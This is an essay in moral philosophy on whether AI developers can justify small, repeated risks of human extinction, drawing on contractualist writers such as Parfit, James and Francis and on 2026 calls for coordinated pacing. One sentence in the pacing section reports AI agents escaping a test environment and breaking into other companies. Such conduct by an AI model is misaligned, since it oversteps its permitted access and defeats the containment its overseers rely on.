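James agrees that ex post objections make it very hard to justify the risks of most public policy, so he recommends the ex ante version. He then has to answer Fried's other complaint, that ex ante reasoning ends in cost-benefit analysis. He replies by separating bad aggregation from good. It is bad to impose a terrible burden on one person because the small gains of many others add up to more. But each person may have reason to let a public body choose policies by adding up costs and benefits, if this improves everyone's prospects and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks she bears. The justification for letting the body do this is still made to each person individually.

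The distinction matters when benefits are uneven. Suppose a general permission costs everyone four years of expected life through the risk of extinction, but gives 90% of people five extra years through better medicine and the remaining 10% nothing. The average person gains 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 years, so someone who adds up gains and losses will approve. A contractualist compares the net year each beneficiary would gain with the four years each other person would lose, and rejects the permission. Fried accepts that the answer may differ when the chances of benefit and harm are uneven, but calls such cases exceptions, at least for bodily harm. AI may well be one of them, since everyone faces the same risk of extinction but only some people benefit.

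*Can Contractualism Be Saved?* takes the sceptical case further, arguing that ex ante contractualism applies only to a few stylised cases that people rarely meet in practice. This objection has some force here too, because the calculations about Maya and Leo need figures that nobody has for real people and real models. A contractualist can still compare two rules when one is clearly safer and adds little burden, but many disputes about AI will be harder.

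James also thinks it matters who can know the total risk. The risk of killing somebody on one drive to the shops may be too small for the driver to take into account, but the same risk repeated over thousands of trips may matter a great deal to the authority that sets the traffic rules. So the ex ante view can require a speed limit without forbidding the drive. Applied to AI, this might mean that counting the total risk is the regulators' job, and that a developer who follows the rules has nothing more to justify. But the comparison is not very close, because a driver cannot be expected to keep track of everyone else's trips, whereas a leading AI company knows who its few main rivals are and roughly what they are building. Where nobody has yet set adequate rules, the company has even less reason to leave the total to someone else.

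### How many developers would use it

The total also depends on how many people we imagine using the permission. Suppose that developers could make 5,000 decisions like those in the running example, but would make only 1,000 of them. If everyone used the permission whenever they could, the risk of extinction would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, and someone with forty years left would lose more than sixteen of them in expectation. If only those who wanted to use it did so, the risk would be 10%.

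The relevant number is how many people would use the permission if people generally accepted it, so the 41% is the wrong figure to use. Accepting a permission means agreeing that people may do something, which doesn't mean they all will. If everybody became a dentist, there would be nobody to grow food, but that is no objection to letting people become dentists, since most people don't want to. The number who would use the permission may be somewhat higher than the number who act that way today. If 200 further decisions are currently on hold because someone has scruples that general acceptance would remove, the total risk is 1 − 0.9^1.2, or about 11.9%.

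Liam Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, objects to judging moral principles by the effects of their general acceptance. Lawmakers can predict a law's effects because enforcement ensures that most people comply. Nobody enforces a moral principle in that way, so Murphy thinks that moral theorists have no reason to assume any particular level of acceptance, and that the effects of an imaginary acceptance are morally irrelevant. The objection is weaker against a permission that developers already use. In the running example they are making the 1,000 decisions anyway, so the 10% doesn't depend on imagining a different world. The objection is stronger against the prohibition that would replace the permission, because developers would have to accept the prohibition before it did much good.

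### Maxims instead of principles

Salomon illustrates this with the ideal world problem. In his Vindictive World, poverty would end if comfortable people generally accepted a principle of giving to poverty relief. They don't accept it, and the people who run the underfunded charities are so bitter about this that they do more harm than good with any money they get. The poor could still reject a principle that lets the comfortable keep their money, since general giving would end poverty. So by Scanlon's test, you would have to give to charities that will use your money to do harm.

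Salomon argues that an exception for worlds where few people give would not repair the principle. The poor could reject the amended principle too, since they would be better off if everyone accepted the simple one.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a cautious company cancels the 50 releases it would have made in the running example, and a careless rival replaces them with 50 that are each three times as dangerous. The total risk rises from 10% to about 10.9%. Because the risk would vanish if everyone accepted a prohibition, the general test seems to require the cautious company to stop, even though stopping makes everybody less safe.

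Salomon objects that the test relies on imagining changes that are not up to the agent. He also rejects judging single acts, because that gives the wrong answer about the cinema and misses what is wrong with standing up a friend for coffee when doing it once does him no harm but doing it repeatedly would make him feel worthless. He instead proposes testing *maxims*, the policies by which a person governs her own conduct over time. On this view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every maxim that would allow it, given what everyone else in fact does.

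Maxim contractualism deals well with a company that makes 50 of the 1,000 decisions without adopting an overall plan. The company still has a policy of releasing any model that adds a small enough risk, and people can object to the whole eleven weeks of expected life that the policy takes from them. The objection of an employee who would lose a month's worth from a change of policy can't outweigh theirs. The company also doesn't have to hold back when a careless rival would take its place, because a policy of holding back in such cases would make people less safe.

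Judging a company that promises to withdraw a model at the first sign of trouble takes more care. In one of Salomon's cases, a doctor can cure a headache with a drug that will kill the patient unless she gives a second drug the next day, and she knows she will be too lazy to give it. He thinks maxim contractualists can either judge her policy as if she will carry it out or take her laziness into account, and he leaves the choice open. For a company whose staff may be slow to withdraw a profitable product, it would be safer to count the chance that they won't withdraw it.

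Salein (2025) replies in *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?* that maxims leave out harms that many people cause together. Salomon considered littering in a town where almost everyone puts their rubbish in a bin. One more litterer makes no noticeable difference, but Salomon says that the litterer treats the others unfairly by enjoying clean streets without doing her part. Salein changes the case so that the wind carries all the litter from fortunate neighbourhoods into poorer ones. The fortunate litterers now gain nothing from other people's restraint, since their own streets stay clean anyway, and each adds too little litter for anyone to object to her policy. Yet littering still seems wrong, and the obvious explanation is the combined effect of their littering.

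A wider notion of fairness would make it unfair to stay out of a joint effort if you ought to care about its result, but Salein doubts that this is enough. If my colleagues invest in my friend's business only to make money, I don't wrong them by not investing, however much I should care about my friend. Salein argues that opting out is unfair because I act in a way that I couldn't allow the others to act. That is a claim about what everyone may do, whereas a maxim governs only one person.

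As in the windy town, AI developers benefit when their rivals are careful, because they would die in an extinction along with everyone else. But Salomon's answer about fairness applies only where there is a practice of restraint for a developer to exploit, and in the running example all the developers use the permission. Suppose twenty companies each make 50 of the 1,000 decisions, and that giving up its policy would be as bad for someone at each company as losing four months of life. Each policy passes, because four months is more than the eleven weeks that the policy takes from any one person. Salomon holds that whatever one agent may do, any similar agent in similar circumstances may do too. So all twenty companies may go ahead, and no one ever gets to object to the four years that they take from her in total.

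Salein doesn't claim to have solved the ideal world problem, and only warns against giving up on principles too quickly while several possible solutions remain underexplored. One way to reduce the problem is to say more about what people should do when others don't comply. A bare exception, which lets developers carry on as long as their rivals do, leaves people with the objection that Salomon attributes to the poor. A better principle might require a developer to hold back if enough rivals will too. Otherwise, she would have to release nothing more dangerous than she must and work for an agreement that binds them all. People would have much less reason to reject this principle, since developers who generally accepted it would probably reach the agreement.

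## The case for judging what developers do together

Even that principle addresses developers one at a time. People might instead object to the developers as a group, because together they create the 10% risk and could remove it. On this approach, the developers must be able to jointly justify the whole risk to each person. Unlike judging the general permission, this approach concerns what a particular set of people are actually doing, so it does not require imagining a world in which everyone accepts a new principle.

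Derek Parfit and Aaron James both defend versions of the idea. Neither was writing about AI, so the applications to it here are inferences.

### Parfit's nuclear engineer

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists ignoring very small chances among the mistakes people make when they reason about small contributions to large effects. He allows that people may sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million chance of causing one death, but not the same chance of causing a million deaths. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less, and reactors in which each component has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. If there were 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each (my numbers), people would run that risk 100,000 times a day, and the chance of a catastrophe within ten days would be about 63%, even though the engineers would have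 ignored the risk from every component.

Parfit thinks a small chance matters if it affects very many people or if people take it very many times. Contractualists can't accept the first claim as he argues for it, because he adds up expected benefits across everyone. He defends voting the same way. One vote in a large marginal state has perhaps a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, but a better president would benefit 200 million people, so the total expected benefit can outweigh the burden of voting.

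Contractualists can accept the point about repetition, because each person may add up the risks she herself runs. An increment of 1 in 9,500 is about a hundred times larger than the chance the engineers ignore, and in the running example everyone faces it a thousand times.

The comparison with reactors is imperfect, though, because whoever designs a reactor is responsible for all its components, while nobody designs the AI industry. A developer who controls only her own part of it can agree that the total risk matters and still ask why that makes her own release wrong.

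### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

Parfit's answer starts from a case in which X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither shot makes any difference. If we looked only at the effects of each act, we would have to say that neither person acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that someone whose act harms nobody can still act wrongly, if the act belongs to "a set of acts that together harm other people". He thinks any plausible moral theory should include this, not just theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

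Similarly, two AI companies might publish the same dangerous technique on the same day, when either publication would have been enough to spread it. Neither publication adds any risk given the other, so on the increment view nobody has a complaint against either company, although everyone would have been safer if neither had published. Under Parfit's principle, people can object to both. The principle also explains what is wrong in Salein's case of the windblown litter.

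In the running example each decision does make a tiny difference, so the closest of Parfit's cases is the Harmless Torturers. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each torturer presses a button that imperceptibly increases every victim's pain. Together they inflict severe pain. Parfit says that each of them acts wrongly because enough people pressing the button causes suffering, the suffering is worst if they all press it, and each of them knows this and believes that enough of the others will press. If we replace the pain with a risk of extinction, the same reasoning implies that a developer acts wrongly if she knows what the industry is doing and expects her rivals to continue.

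Parfit could have given a simpler explanation, that each torturer causes a large amount of suffering by adding a thousand tiny pains. He prefers not to rely on it because of a variant in which the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and only one torturer comes to work and presses the button once. Parfit is inclined to think that this torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, whereas almost nobody doubts that the thousand torturers act wrongly. A contractualist has another reason to avoid the simpler explanation, because it adds up pains across victims.

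The variant also shows a drawback of judging the group. Suppose that nearly all of the 10% risk came from asteroids and natural pandemics, and that a single developer added 1 in 9,500. Everyone would be in the same danger as in the running example, but the developer would not belong to a group that had created it, and her release might be easy to justify. It may seem odd to the people in danger that their complaint depends on where the rest of the risk comes from. I think the source matters because developers, unlike asteroids, could do what the people in danger are asking and hold back.

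Parfit's reasoning also applies to safety work. In another of his cases, a thousand people each have a pint of water, and could pour it into a cart so that the water is shared equally among a thousand wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he won't notice. Parfit thinks each person should still pour in her pint if enough others do. A month of extra testing that is worth only a day and a half of life to each person is a contribution of the same kind. The increment view lets a developer skip it to give one patient a somewhat larger benefit. On Parfit's view, she may have to do it as her part of a joint effort that is worth years to everyone.

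### Who belongs to the group

Almost any harm could have been avoided if enough people had acted differently, including people who had nothing to do with it. Parfit points out that if two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but that doesn't make Astaire a killer. He therefore says that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it by all acting differently.

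This rule is hard to apply to independent risks. If humanity died out because of the 417th decision, the developer who made it could have prevented the extinction alone, so the rule would leave the other 999 out of the group. Nobody knows in advance which decision will be fatal, so contractualists would have to define the group by the risk and not by the eventual harm. All 1,000 developers would have to act differently to remove the whole 10% risk, but any 905 or so could bring it down to 1%, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit meets the same difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform to lift a hundred trapped miners to safety, though the weight of four would have been enough. He accepts that the rule needs a further claim to cover this case.

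The rule deals better with the common excuse that someone more reckless would build the technology anyway. In one of Parfit's cases, X tricks someone into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then does something that saves another person's life and, as a side effect, kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y does nothing wrong and X alone is responsible for the death. A careful company racing a reckless one may see itself as Y, since the danger already exists and its release does some good.

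Whether the comparison holds depends on what the careful company would have done if the reckless one had stopped. If the careful company would also have stopped, the reckless company could have removed the danger by itself and is solely responsible. If the careful company would have gone ahead anyway, removing the danger would have required both to stop, so both are responsible.

Both companies may truthfully say that they would stop if the other did. In that case, either could end the race by stopping first, as long as the other would notice and follow. Each company by itself is then a smallest group that could have prevented the danger, so neither can shift the blame to the other.

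### James on systemic risk

Aaron James, whose defence of ex ante objections came up in connection with Fried, discusses group responsibility in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017). His main examples are financial crises and climate change, where many people act in connected ways, perhaps without realising it, and their combined actions create the danger. Each person's action is not wrong on its own and does not significantly change the risk. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), an article that discusses James's argument, calls each person's action a negligible cause.

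James wants to explain the intuitions that systematically imposing such a risk can be unjust even if the harm never happens, and that there may still be nobody in particular to blame.

Gregory Keating, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the first intuition with a contrast. If a driver runs a red light and just misses your foot, you are frightened and angry, but you soon get over it, and the law generally doesn't compensate you for a risk that didn't injure you. But people who live beside a factory that regularly releases a toxin face the threat of cancer for the rest of their lives, even if they never get it, and many live there because they can't afford anywhere safer. According to Keating, James argues that exposing vulnerable people to risk in this way treats them as worth less than others, whether or not it ever injures them.

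Part of this argument doesn't carry over to extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike, but the benefits of AI may still be very uneven. And if James is right, developers who impose a 10% risk of extinction without justification wrong people even if everybody survives.

James explains both intuitions by a duty he calls *collective due care*. People often have good reason to take part in activities that create systemic risk, such as banking or transport. In return, they collectively owe it to those at risk to make sure that the risk is well regulated and fairly shared. Fairness requires them to take the reasonably available precautions, so that each person at risk, and not just the group as a whole, can expect to gain more than she loses.

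Suppose a permission shortens everyone's expected life by four years but gives nine people in ten an extra five through better medicine. It fails this test because the remaining tenth only lose. Governments could spread the medical benefits evenly, so that everyone would gain 4.5 years and lose four. Even then, the developers would still owe people any reasonably available precaution. For example, an independent check that reduced the risk from 10% to 2% would reduce everyone's loss from four years to less than one.

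James assigns responsibility for this in two stages. The participants as a group first have a duty to bring the system under adequate rules. That duty is then divided among individuals and institutions, each of which has to do a fair share of creating and supporting those rules. Someone can therefore do nothing wrong by taking part and still be to blame for not helping to govern the system.

Keating thinks lawyers might contribute by reviving enterprise liability, which makes businesses pay for the harms their activities typically cause. That might make developers more careful about smaller disasters, but nobody would be left to sue over an extinction. Collective due care has a similar problem. Barry (2020), in *The regulation of harm in international trade*, criticises James's earlier use of the principle to decide when economic integration does people unjustified harm, for example by putting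 them out of work. Whether or not the principle works there, a government can compensate a worker who loses her job to foreign competition. Nobody could be compensated for extinction, so due care would have to consist entirely of precautions.

### Where Parfit and James disagree

Suppose one AI company keeps releasing models but campaigns hard for a law that would limit everyone's releases. A rival stops releasing models but pays lobbyists to defeat the law.

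On Parfit's view, the first company's releases are wrong if they belong to a set of acts that together endanger everyone, and its campaign doesn't change that. James can treat the company as he would a commuter who drives to work and votes for a carbon tax. The company takes part in a dangerous system but does its share to bring that system under control. He would blame the rival, which no longer adds to the danger but obstructs people trying to regulate it.

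Parfit would probably blame the rival too, for a different reason. He imagines two people who each choose between two options. If both choose the first, the outcome is second-best; if both choose the second, it is best; and if they choose differently, it is bad. If the other person has chosen the first option, your best response is to choose it too, so you can both be stuck there indefinitely. Parfit says you may make the best choice given what the other person does and still fail to do what you ought to do. He thinks you should also ask whether you belong to a group that could do better, and persuade the group to do so if you can. Two AI companies could be in this position if racing together is bad, slowing down together is better, and slowing down alone gives the lead to a less careful rival.

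The main disagreement is about the company that campaigns for limits and keeps developing AI in the meantime. A worry about James's view is that everyone might do a fair share of the campaigning while the risk stays at 10%, leaving the people in danger with a serious complaint but nobody to hold responsible for it. Parfit's view, on the other hand, may hold too many people responsible. A cleaner at an AI company who knows about the danger also contributes slightly to it, and it seems harsh to say that she acts wrongly by going to work. Contractualists can soften this by letting her object to what she would lose under a duty to resign. But then they must again work out how to compare her loss with her tiny contribution, a question that appealing to the group was meant to avoid.

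### A handful of leading companies

James can call participants innocent because none of them significantly changes the risk alone. That is true of a commuter, and probably of most people involved with AI, including customers, small shareholders and most engineers. It is much less clearly true of the leading developers.

Suppose that five companies make 200 decisions each in the running example. If one of them stopped and the others carried on, the risk would fall from 10% to about 8.1%. Someone with forty years left would gain about nine months of expected life, which would outweigh the complaint of an employee for whom stopping would be as bad as losing four months. When there were twenty companies making 50 decisions each, the employee's complaint was stronger, because each company's policy shortened anyone's expected life by only eleven weeks.

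The company could reply that the others would not carry on as before. Its customers and researchers would move to its rivals, the rivals would release more, and the total risk would hardly change. If so, James's condition is met after all, but only because the rivals would step in. Five companies could agree to change that much more easily than millions of commuters could change how they travel.

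Keating also mentions that many of us have no choice but to take part in practices that create systemic risk. This applies to someone who needs a car to get to work. A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model has more choice, even if it would lose investors by declining. It therefore seems that James should treat the leading developers more strictly than the other participants. The developers share the collective duty, and people can also object directly to the developers' own conduct.

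### The calls for pacing in 2026

Many people who work at these companies say the problem is collective. On 28 July 2026, employees of several of them published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day the number had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

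The blogger thezvi reproduces most of the open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say there is a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also say that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier development as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

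OpenAI responded in a statement, which thezvi also quotes, that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it. The company said it hoped to contribute to work, led by the US government, on the tools this would require. A week before the employees' statement, OpenAI had revealed that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

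In a letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI call on AI companies to work together to remove the risk of a catastrophe. They think coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent one.

### What it is worth to say "we will if they will"

The signatories accept that the risk is serious, that participants can't easily leave the race one by one, and that adequate rules are lacking. That is most of what James needs for a collective duty. By asking for tools to govern the system, they do part of what the duty requires. Whether they have done enough depends on what else they could do. An engineer with no say over her company's plans may have done much of her fair share by signing. A chief executive could also tell his rivals which limits he would accept, put the company's money and staff into ways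 of checking compliance, and support laws that would bind the company. For him, asking the government to help develop tools is a small part of what the duty requires, and I doubt it would be enough on its own.

The July statement also falls short of what Parfit calls a conditional agreement, in which each person promises to act in a certain way if everyone else makes the same promise. If people are trustworthy, each has a reason to join, because she knows that the agreement won't take effect without her. Parfit expects unanimity to be hard to reach in large groups, but there are only a few leading developers. The statement falls short because it doesn't specify what anyone would do, so a company that endorsed it could never be in breach.

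A definite promise would make a large difference, as another of Parfit's rescue cases helps to show. A hundred people will die unless all four available rescuers take part, and each rescuer could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. A rescuer should stay, because if she leaves, all hundred die. Crediting her with only a quarter of the hundred lives would wrongly suggest that she does more good by leaving.

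Suppose that four developers could reduce the total extinction risk from 10% to 5% by slowing down together, but only if all four take part. Three have committed on condition that the fourth joins. If the fourth refuses, everyone's risk stays five percentage points higher than it would have been, which means two fewer years of expected life for someone with forty left. Even on the increment view, people have a strong complaint against that. If the fourth company had thought there was only a 10% chance that the others would follow its lead, its refusal would have reduced that person's expected life by about ten weeks. So credible promises from its rivals make a company's refusal much harder to justify, even though its own models are no more dangerous than before.

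Vague promises don't have this effect, and they can give everyone an excuse to wait. Parfit notes that people who dislike free-riding will do their share if they are assured that many others will, but that this dislike can't create the assurance. A company could help provide it by doing something useful that doesn't depend on its rivals, such as letting outside inspectors observe its training runs. This might reduce the risk only slightly, so it would count for little on the increment view. But it would give rivals some evidence that the company would keep a promise to slow down, and it would start to build the oversight that James thinks the participants owe.

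The signatories point out that the tools don't yet exist, which is a fair defence for a company accused of not joining an agreement. The defence is weak if the company does little to develop those tools or skips precautions it could take without an agreement.

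## The case for adding up small risks across people

A contractualist who drops the ban on adding up complaints across people can object to a single release without asking what other developers are doing. In the running example, one release shortens the expected life of someone with forty years left by only a day and a half. But if all 8 billion people had forty years left, together they would lose about 34 million years of expected life.

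Contractualists who think no number of headaches can outweigh a life can adopt partial aggregation. They then have to decide whether a tiny risk of death is relevant when weighed against a certain death. Curran argued that it isn't, but Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that it is.

### Texans and New Yorkers

In Francis's main case, a hundred Texans will certainly die unless you save them, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that something will kill eight million New Yorkers at once. You know all these people by name, and you can either save the Texans or remove the risk to New York. Removing the risk saves 800 lives in expectation, compared with 100 for saving the Texans.

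The standard ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans. Ex ante, each New Yorker's claim has a weight of 0.0001, which is too small to be relevant to a Texan's claim of 1, so the view does not add up the eight million claims. Ex post, there is a 99.99% chance that nobody in New York would have died anyway, and most ex post theorists discount each claim accordingly. One decision in the running example imposes almost exactly the same risk as the New Yorkers face on a thousand times as many people.

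Francis thinks both views are wrong. Against the ex ante view, he imagines a lottery that will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random and kill them. You can rescue either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so on the ex ante view you should rescue Ted and let 800 people die, which Francis thinks is surely false. The view looks even worse if the lottery will instead kill a trillion of a quintillion people from Andromeda, and you could save either them or Ted's left hand.

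Steuwer finds the ex ante verdict defensible when the chances are objective. He thinks it begs the question to describe rescuing Ted as leaving 800 people dead rather than as leaving eight million people with a small chance of dying. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, and that anyone may appeal to the moral importance of the deaths.

Francis argues against the ex post view with a case in which 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. You can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger. Since there is a 99% chance that somebody will die, an ex post theorist treats the case as if one person held all 99 million tickets, and tells you to stop the lottery. The theorist must then treat the broken fingers as irrelevant, because otherwise 99 million of them would outweigh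 the risk of one death.

But if Bill is the only person with a ticket, you may surely let him run a one-in-100-million risk to spare 99 million people a broken finger. After all, you may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, although driving puts pedestrians at a tiny risk. So the fingers are relevant when only Bill's claim competes with them, but not when 99 million claims exactly like his do. Francis objects that this makes the power of Bill's claim depend on how many other people are in the same position. The usual reason for rejecting utilitarianism is that we should consider people's claims one at a time, and he thinks the ex post view fails to do that.

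Michael Otsuka answers that somebody will almost certainly die, and that this person, whoever it turns out to be, has a strong claim. Francis asks who has this claim. Bill doesn't, because he faces the same tiny risk as when he was alone, and neither does anyone else with a ticket. None of the 99 million people faces a 99% risk of death.

### Relevance from the harm, weight from the probability

Francis builds his own view from these objections. If you should rescue the 800 New Yorkers instead of Ted, each New Yorker's claim against a one-in-10,000 risk must be relevant to a claim against certain death. And if the relevance of one person's claim doesn't depend on what happens to other people, it doesn't matter whether the lottery is certain to kill 800 random New Yorkers or has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing every New Yorker, because each person's prospects are the same either way. So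 the New Yorkers' claims are relevant in the original case too, where they outweigh the Texans' claims by 800 to 100.

The second step matters most for extinction. An ex post contractualist holds that people have weak complaints against an AI catastrophe because they would all live or die together. If Francis is right, their shared fate can't make those complaints irrelevant.

But a small risk of death can't be strong in every respect, or Bill's risk would make the broken fingers irrelevant. Francis therefore distinguishes three senses in which philosophers call a claim strong. It may add a lot to the total, stay relevant next to stronger claims, or make weaker claims irrelevant. On his view, whether a claim stays relevant depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, while what it adds to the total and which claims it can exclude depend on the expected loss. A New Yorker's claim therefore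 counts, because she could lose her life, but it adds only 0.0001 to the total and excludes hardly any other claims.

The view gives a sensible answer about the unexploded mine in Reibetanz Moreau's field. Each labourer's complaint is worth 0.1 against 1 for your pneumonia, but a hundred of them add up to 10, so you should get out of bed. The view doesn't change the ex ante verdict on Rüger's hostages. Letting the villain kill one of them is in every hostage's interest beforehand, so none of them has a claim against it. Francis regards this as an advantage, since the view also permits vaccines that carry a small independent risk for each child.

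Curran would probably still say that the New Yorkers' claims are irrelevant, because each of them would have a duty to accept a one-in-10,000 risk to save a dying stranger. Francis uses a different test, on which a claim is irrelevant only if it would be disrespectful to cite it as a reason for not meeting a stronger one. Telling a dying man that you were busy curing headaches is disrespectful. Telling the Texans that you were protecting eight million people from a small risk of death might be a mistake, but Francis doesn't think it is disrespectful. People's intuitions about respect may differ here, so the case for adding up small risks has to depend mainly on the lottery argument.

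### One release

Francis does not discuss AI, but his view is easy to apply to one release in the running example. The release could kill everyone alive, so each person's complaint is relevant whatever the competing claims are. Together, the complaints weigh as much as 840,000 certain deaths. An engineer who would lose the equivalent of a month of life if her company cancelled the release has a claim that weighs about 0.002 as much as one certain death. It would take about 400 million such claims to outweigh the complaints against the release.

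Adding up small risks across people also supports safety work. An extra month of testing that lowers the risk by 1 in 9,500 saves 840,000 lives in expectation, so a developer can't skip it because one patient would lose a few weeks to the delay. Arthur, the philanthropist in Curran's example, should fund the security research because it saves more lives in expectation than the medical treatment.

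Benefits add up too, including quite small ones, because each person's complaint against the release is worth only a day and a half of life, which is too little to make modest benefits irrelevant. So the release would be permissible if it gave everyone medical benefits worth two days of life, or if it gave a billion people benefits worth two weeks each and everyone else nothing.

The sums are also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, so on Francis's view a developer should not take that chance to save seven people who would otherwise certainly die. A contractualist who compares complaints one by one can ignore the difference between one in a billion and one in ten billion. Someone who sums over everyone alive often can't, and nobody can estimate the danger from a particular model that precisely.

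Francis also offers no general rule for cases where the agent and the people at risk would estimate the risk differently. This matters for AI because a developer often knows more about her model than the public does. Francis assumes that both sides have the same information because he wants the claims we attribute to people to match the risks they think they face. Otherwise, someone could bring back Otsuka's strong claim by assigning it to "the person who will lose the most", who has a 99% chance of dying in the ticket lottery although no named person does. Relabelling people can't produce a stronger claim in the case of extinction, since everyone would die together.

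### When the same choice comes up again and again

Another argument for summing is that people who refuse to sum tend to judge one choice differently from a long series of identical choices. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) starts from two judgements that he expects most people to share. The first is that if you could either save Jones's life on one island or cure a billion people's headaches on another, you should save Jones. The second is that you may expose someone to a negligible risk of death to give her a small benefit, for example by driving her to the airport or serving her raw fish.

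Dougherty argues that we can't both refuse to let one person die to spare many others a headache and accept a tiny risk of death to spare someone a headache. Suppose someone has swallowed a poison that will give her a headache and then kill her. One antidote is certain to save her life but won't cure the headache. Another will also cure the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If that risk is small enough, you may give her the second antidote. You may then give it to the next victim, and the next. After enough billions of victims, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion has died and the rest have avoided a headache. You have then let some people die to spare many others a headache, which is the kind of trade you had to refuse when you saved Jones.

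Parfit would probably reply that we may ignore a small chance once but not when people take it very many times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake if the risks are independent. Suppose you wonder whether you left the gas on. Whether you should go back and check depends on today's risk and today's inconvenience, not on what you did last week. If the time you save by never going back isn't worth the total risk, the time you save today isn't worth today's risk.

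In the running example, comparing complaints one by one permits each of the 1,000 releases, because the engineer's complaint outweighs any other individual's, yet people could reject a general permission to make them all. Summing avoids this mismatch because a thousand releases have roughly a thousand times the harms and benefits of one. If the harms of all the releases together outweigh the benefits, the same is true of the average release.

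Dougherty considers whether the ex ante view could reconcile his two judgements, since the chancy antidote is in every victim's interest and abandoning Jones is not in Jones's. He rejects it because of a case in which a roulette wheel distributes antidotes to a billion poisoned people. You can supply either a billion vials that save lives but leave headaches, or one fewer vial of an antidote that also cures headaches. Everyone's prospects may be slightly better with the headache cure, but one person is sure to die, and Dougherty finds this unacceptable. He doesn't say which of his judgements we should abandon. Perhaps we misjudge the headaches because nobody can properly imagine a billion of them. Or perhaps we are too relaxed about tiny risks because we take them every day, though lifts to the airport, sushi and kisses would all be ruled out if we refused to impose such risks.

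Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, draws the stronger conclusion that no version of partial aggregation can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, retells his cases in a slightly simplified form:

- You can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that somebody else will die. Partial aggregationists think you should snap.
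- You can cure a zillion headaches by snapping your fingers, but one random person out of a zillion others will die. They think you must not.
- You walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end, a machine draws a ticket and kills anyone who holds it.

Pressing one button seems just like snapping your fingers in the first case, so you may press each of them. But if you press them all, you cure a zillion headaches and kill one random person, which partial aggregationists forbid in the second case.

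Francis can avoid the contradiction by allowing you to snap in the second case, where no one faces more than a one-in-a-zillion risk. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to save a known person from death rather than cure any number of headaches, yet cure the headaches when it is certain that some unknown person will die. Francis answers that most of us already accept such trades. Air pollution killed around 3.3 million people in 2015. If screens on aeroplanes cause pollution in proportion to their share of the world economy, then by his rough estimate making them kills between 100 and 330 people a year. It is not obvious that we should stop making them, but it would be much more obvious if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

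### Lazar's combined answer

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar wants to keep three judgements that seem to conflict. The first is that saving a life matters more than curing any number of headaches. The second is that, in a single choice, if the risk of death is low enough, we should cure enough headaches instead of removing the risk. The third is that we may keep taking such risks even though we know that somebody will eventually die. For example, we plant trees beside highways because they look nice, and over the years one of them will probably contribute to a fatal crash.

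He thinks that neither the ex ante view nor the ex post view fits all our judgments about these cases. On the ex ante view, we would have to spare one person a 50% risk of death rather than remove a one-in-ten-million risk from others, however many deaths we could expect among them. The version of the ex post view he examines avoids that result and also permits imposing a single one-in-100,000 risk of death to prevent headaches. But it forbids a series of 100,000 such choices, because the series leads to one expected death. If we followed it consistently, we would have to give up many ordinary activities.

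Lazar's solution starts from our duties to rescue people. You have no claim to keep a benefit if you would have a duty to give it up for people whose interests compete with yours. To apply this to risk, he compares each person's risk with the total expected harm to everyone on the other side, counting only the relevant harms. If you could prevent a bombing, the risk you would have to run depends on how many deaths you could expect to prevent. It doesn't matter much whether the bomb is in an airport lounge, where it endangers a few people a lot, or in a subway station, where it endangers more people a little. But no number of headaches would give you a duty to run a 90% risk of dying. Lazar later refines this principle, keeping both the ex ante and the ex post perspectives.

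On this approach, the engineer in the running example has no claim that her company should go ahead with the release, because she would surely have a duty to give up something worth a month of life if that prevented 840,000 expected deaths. The comparison with roadside trees doesn't justify the releases either, because each motorist's risk from the trees stays tiny over a lifetime, while each person's risk from the 1,000 decisions grows to 10%.

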